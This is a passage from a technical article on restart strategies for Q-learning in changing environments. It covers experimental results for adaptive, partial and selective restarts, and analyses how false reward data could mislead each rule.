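A selective restart changes only some Q-values. After each step, the learner adds the reward to its estimate of the next state's value and compares the sum with that from its previous visit. In the pseudocode, the learner restarts when the difference is at least the increase that a partial restart would use, although the main text reverses this inequality. The learner then raises or lowers the Q-values of the recorded steps that led to this state, with the largest changes for actions that already have high Q-values.

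### The experiments

Nonaka and colleagues tested these rules in the combination lock and in RandomMDP, a generator of random environments that gradually turns one set of rewards and transitions into another. The RandomMDP test had five states, five actions and 10,000 episodes of five steps each. The lock test had 20,000 episodes, and the learner sometimes failed even when it chose the correct action. Each result is an average over five runs.

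| Method | Test | Reduction in dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and partial restarts | RandomMDP | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Lock with abrupt swaps | 45% |
| Selective restarts | Lock with abrupt swaps | 91% |

Better timing probably explains most of the gain in RandomMDP. Under Mao and colleagues' formula, RestartQ-UCB restarts there about every 380 episodes, which allows only about 15 visits per Q-value between restarts. Nonaka and colleagues observed that most of these restarts came when the old policy was still earning the maximum, while the adaptive rule rarely restarted. The partial rule could have helped only if it used the change since the last restart, not the total reward budget. That budget was 5 in this test, and raising a Q-value by 5 takes it at least to its maximum, as a full restart would.

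The 91% figure measures the combined effect of selective restarts and RandomizedQ, a different learning algorithm that updates its Q-values after every step. Nonaka and colleagues did not include RandomizedQ without restarts among the baselines, so RandomizedQ may account for part of the improvement. The selective method also began to drift away from the best policy after thousands of episodes.

RestartQ-UCB did best in these tests with δ = 2, which sets the margin for chance error to zero but is meaningless as a failure probability. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the margin stayed too wide for a whole epoch. But the guarantee depends on the margin, which also protects against false data.

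### The same rules under attack

None of these experiments included an attacker, but the rules show where one could strike. When RestartQ-UCB runs without a margin in the combination lock, the first stage has five visits, so an attacker who reports the better lock's final reward as 0 five times brings that Q-value down to 0. The learner soon switches to the other lock. Because Q-values cannot rise within an epoch, it stays there until the next restart and loses 0.75 per episode. The attack takes five units of corruption, however long the epoch is. With the margin for a failure probability of 0.01, the same attack would not lower the Q-value, because the margin after five visits is above 6.

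A full restart ends this damage at the next epoch. A partial restart may not, because it relies on a learned Q-value never falling below the lowest optimal value in the epoch, and false data break this assumption. Suppose the designer expects rewards to change by at most 0.1 between restarts. The poisoned lock's value rises to 0.1 after one restart, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three. It exceeds the other lock's 0.25 only after the third restart, so the learner loses 0.75 per episode for two further epochs. If the expected change were 0.01, the learner would need 26 restarts to recover. A smaller expected change therefore lets a partial restart preserve more true knowledge, but it also makes false knowledge last longer.

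In the partial restart of RestartQ-UCB, the old Q-value sets an upper limit on the new one. A value of 0.3 therefore cannot rise before the next restart, even after a thousand true rewards of 1. BARBAR avoids this problem because its old estimates never enter the new averages.

The adaptive rule reads the observed reward, which the attacker can falsify. Rearranged, the condition for a restart is

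r_B − r_C > (r_B − r_L)/n

Suppose the learner earned a reward of 100 in its first window and 400 in its best, and 20 windows remain. A drop of just over 15 in the observed reward then triggers a restart. The learner spends a window relearning and loses about 300, or 20 for each unit of corruption. With 100 windows left, a drop of just over 3 is enough, and each unit of corruption causes a loss of about 100. The attacker can repeat this once the learner has settled again. In a noisy environment, chance could also trigger needless restarts.

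Double-Restart Q-UCB also depends on observed rewards, but an attacker needs far more corruption to mislead it. In the example with a million episodes, the reward from one phase can reach 64,000, so lowering one candidate's score by 10% of that maximum takes 6,400 units of corruption. That changes only one of the 125 scores that Exp3.P uses.

The adaptive rule can also fail to restart when it should. If an attacker misleads the learner during its first window, the wrong policy's reward becomes the best on record. That reward stays steady after the attack ends, so the restart condition is never met as long as the reward is no lower than what the learner earned while exploring. A few false rewards at the start can then cause losses for the whole run, as they do for elimination without restarts. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also misses any change that does not lower the learner's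 reward. They suggest adding widely spaced scheduled restarts to preserve some guarantee in bad environments. If these were full restarts, they would also limit how long an early attack could do harm.

Selective restarts respond to single observations, so one false reward can trigger them. In the lock, suppose the final correct action is worth 1, the other four actions are worth 0 and the limit on honest change is 0.75. If the attacker reports one final reward as 0, the rule lowers the Q-value of the correct action one step earlier by about 0.3. If the learner returns to the lock, the next true reward triggers a change in the other direction and restores about 0.25 of that. If the two locks were closer in value, the same false reward could make the learner switch to the other lock, and a true reward might not reverse the change for a long time.
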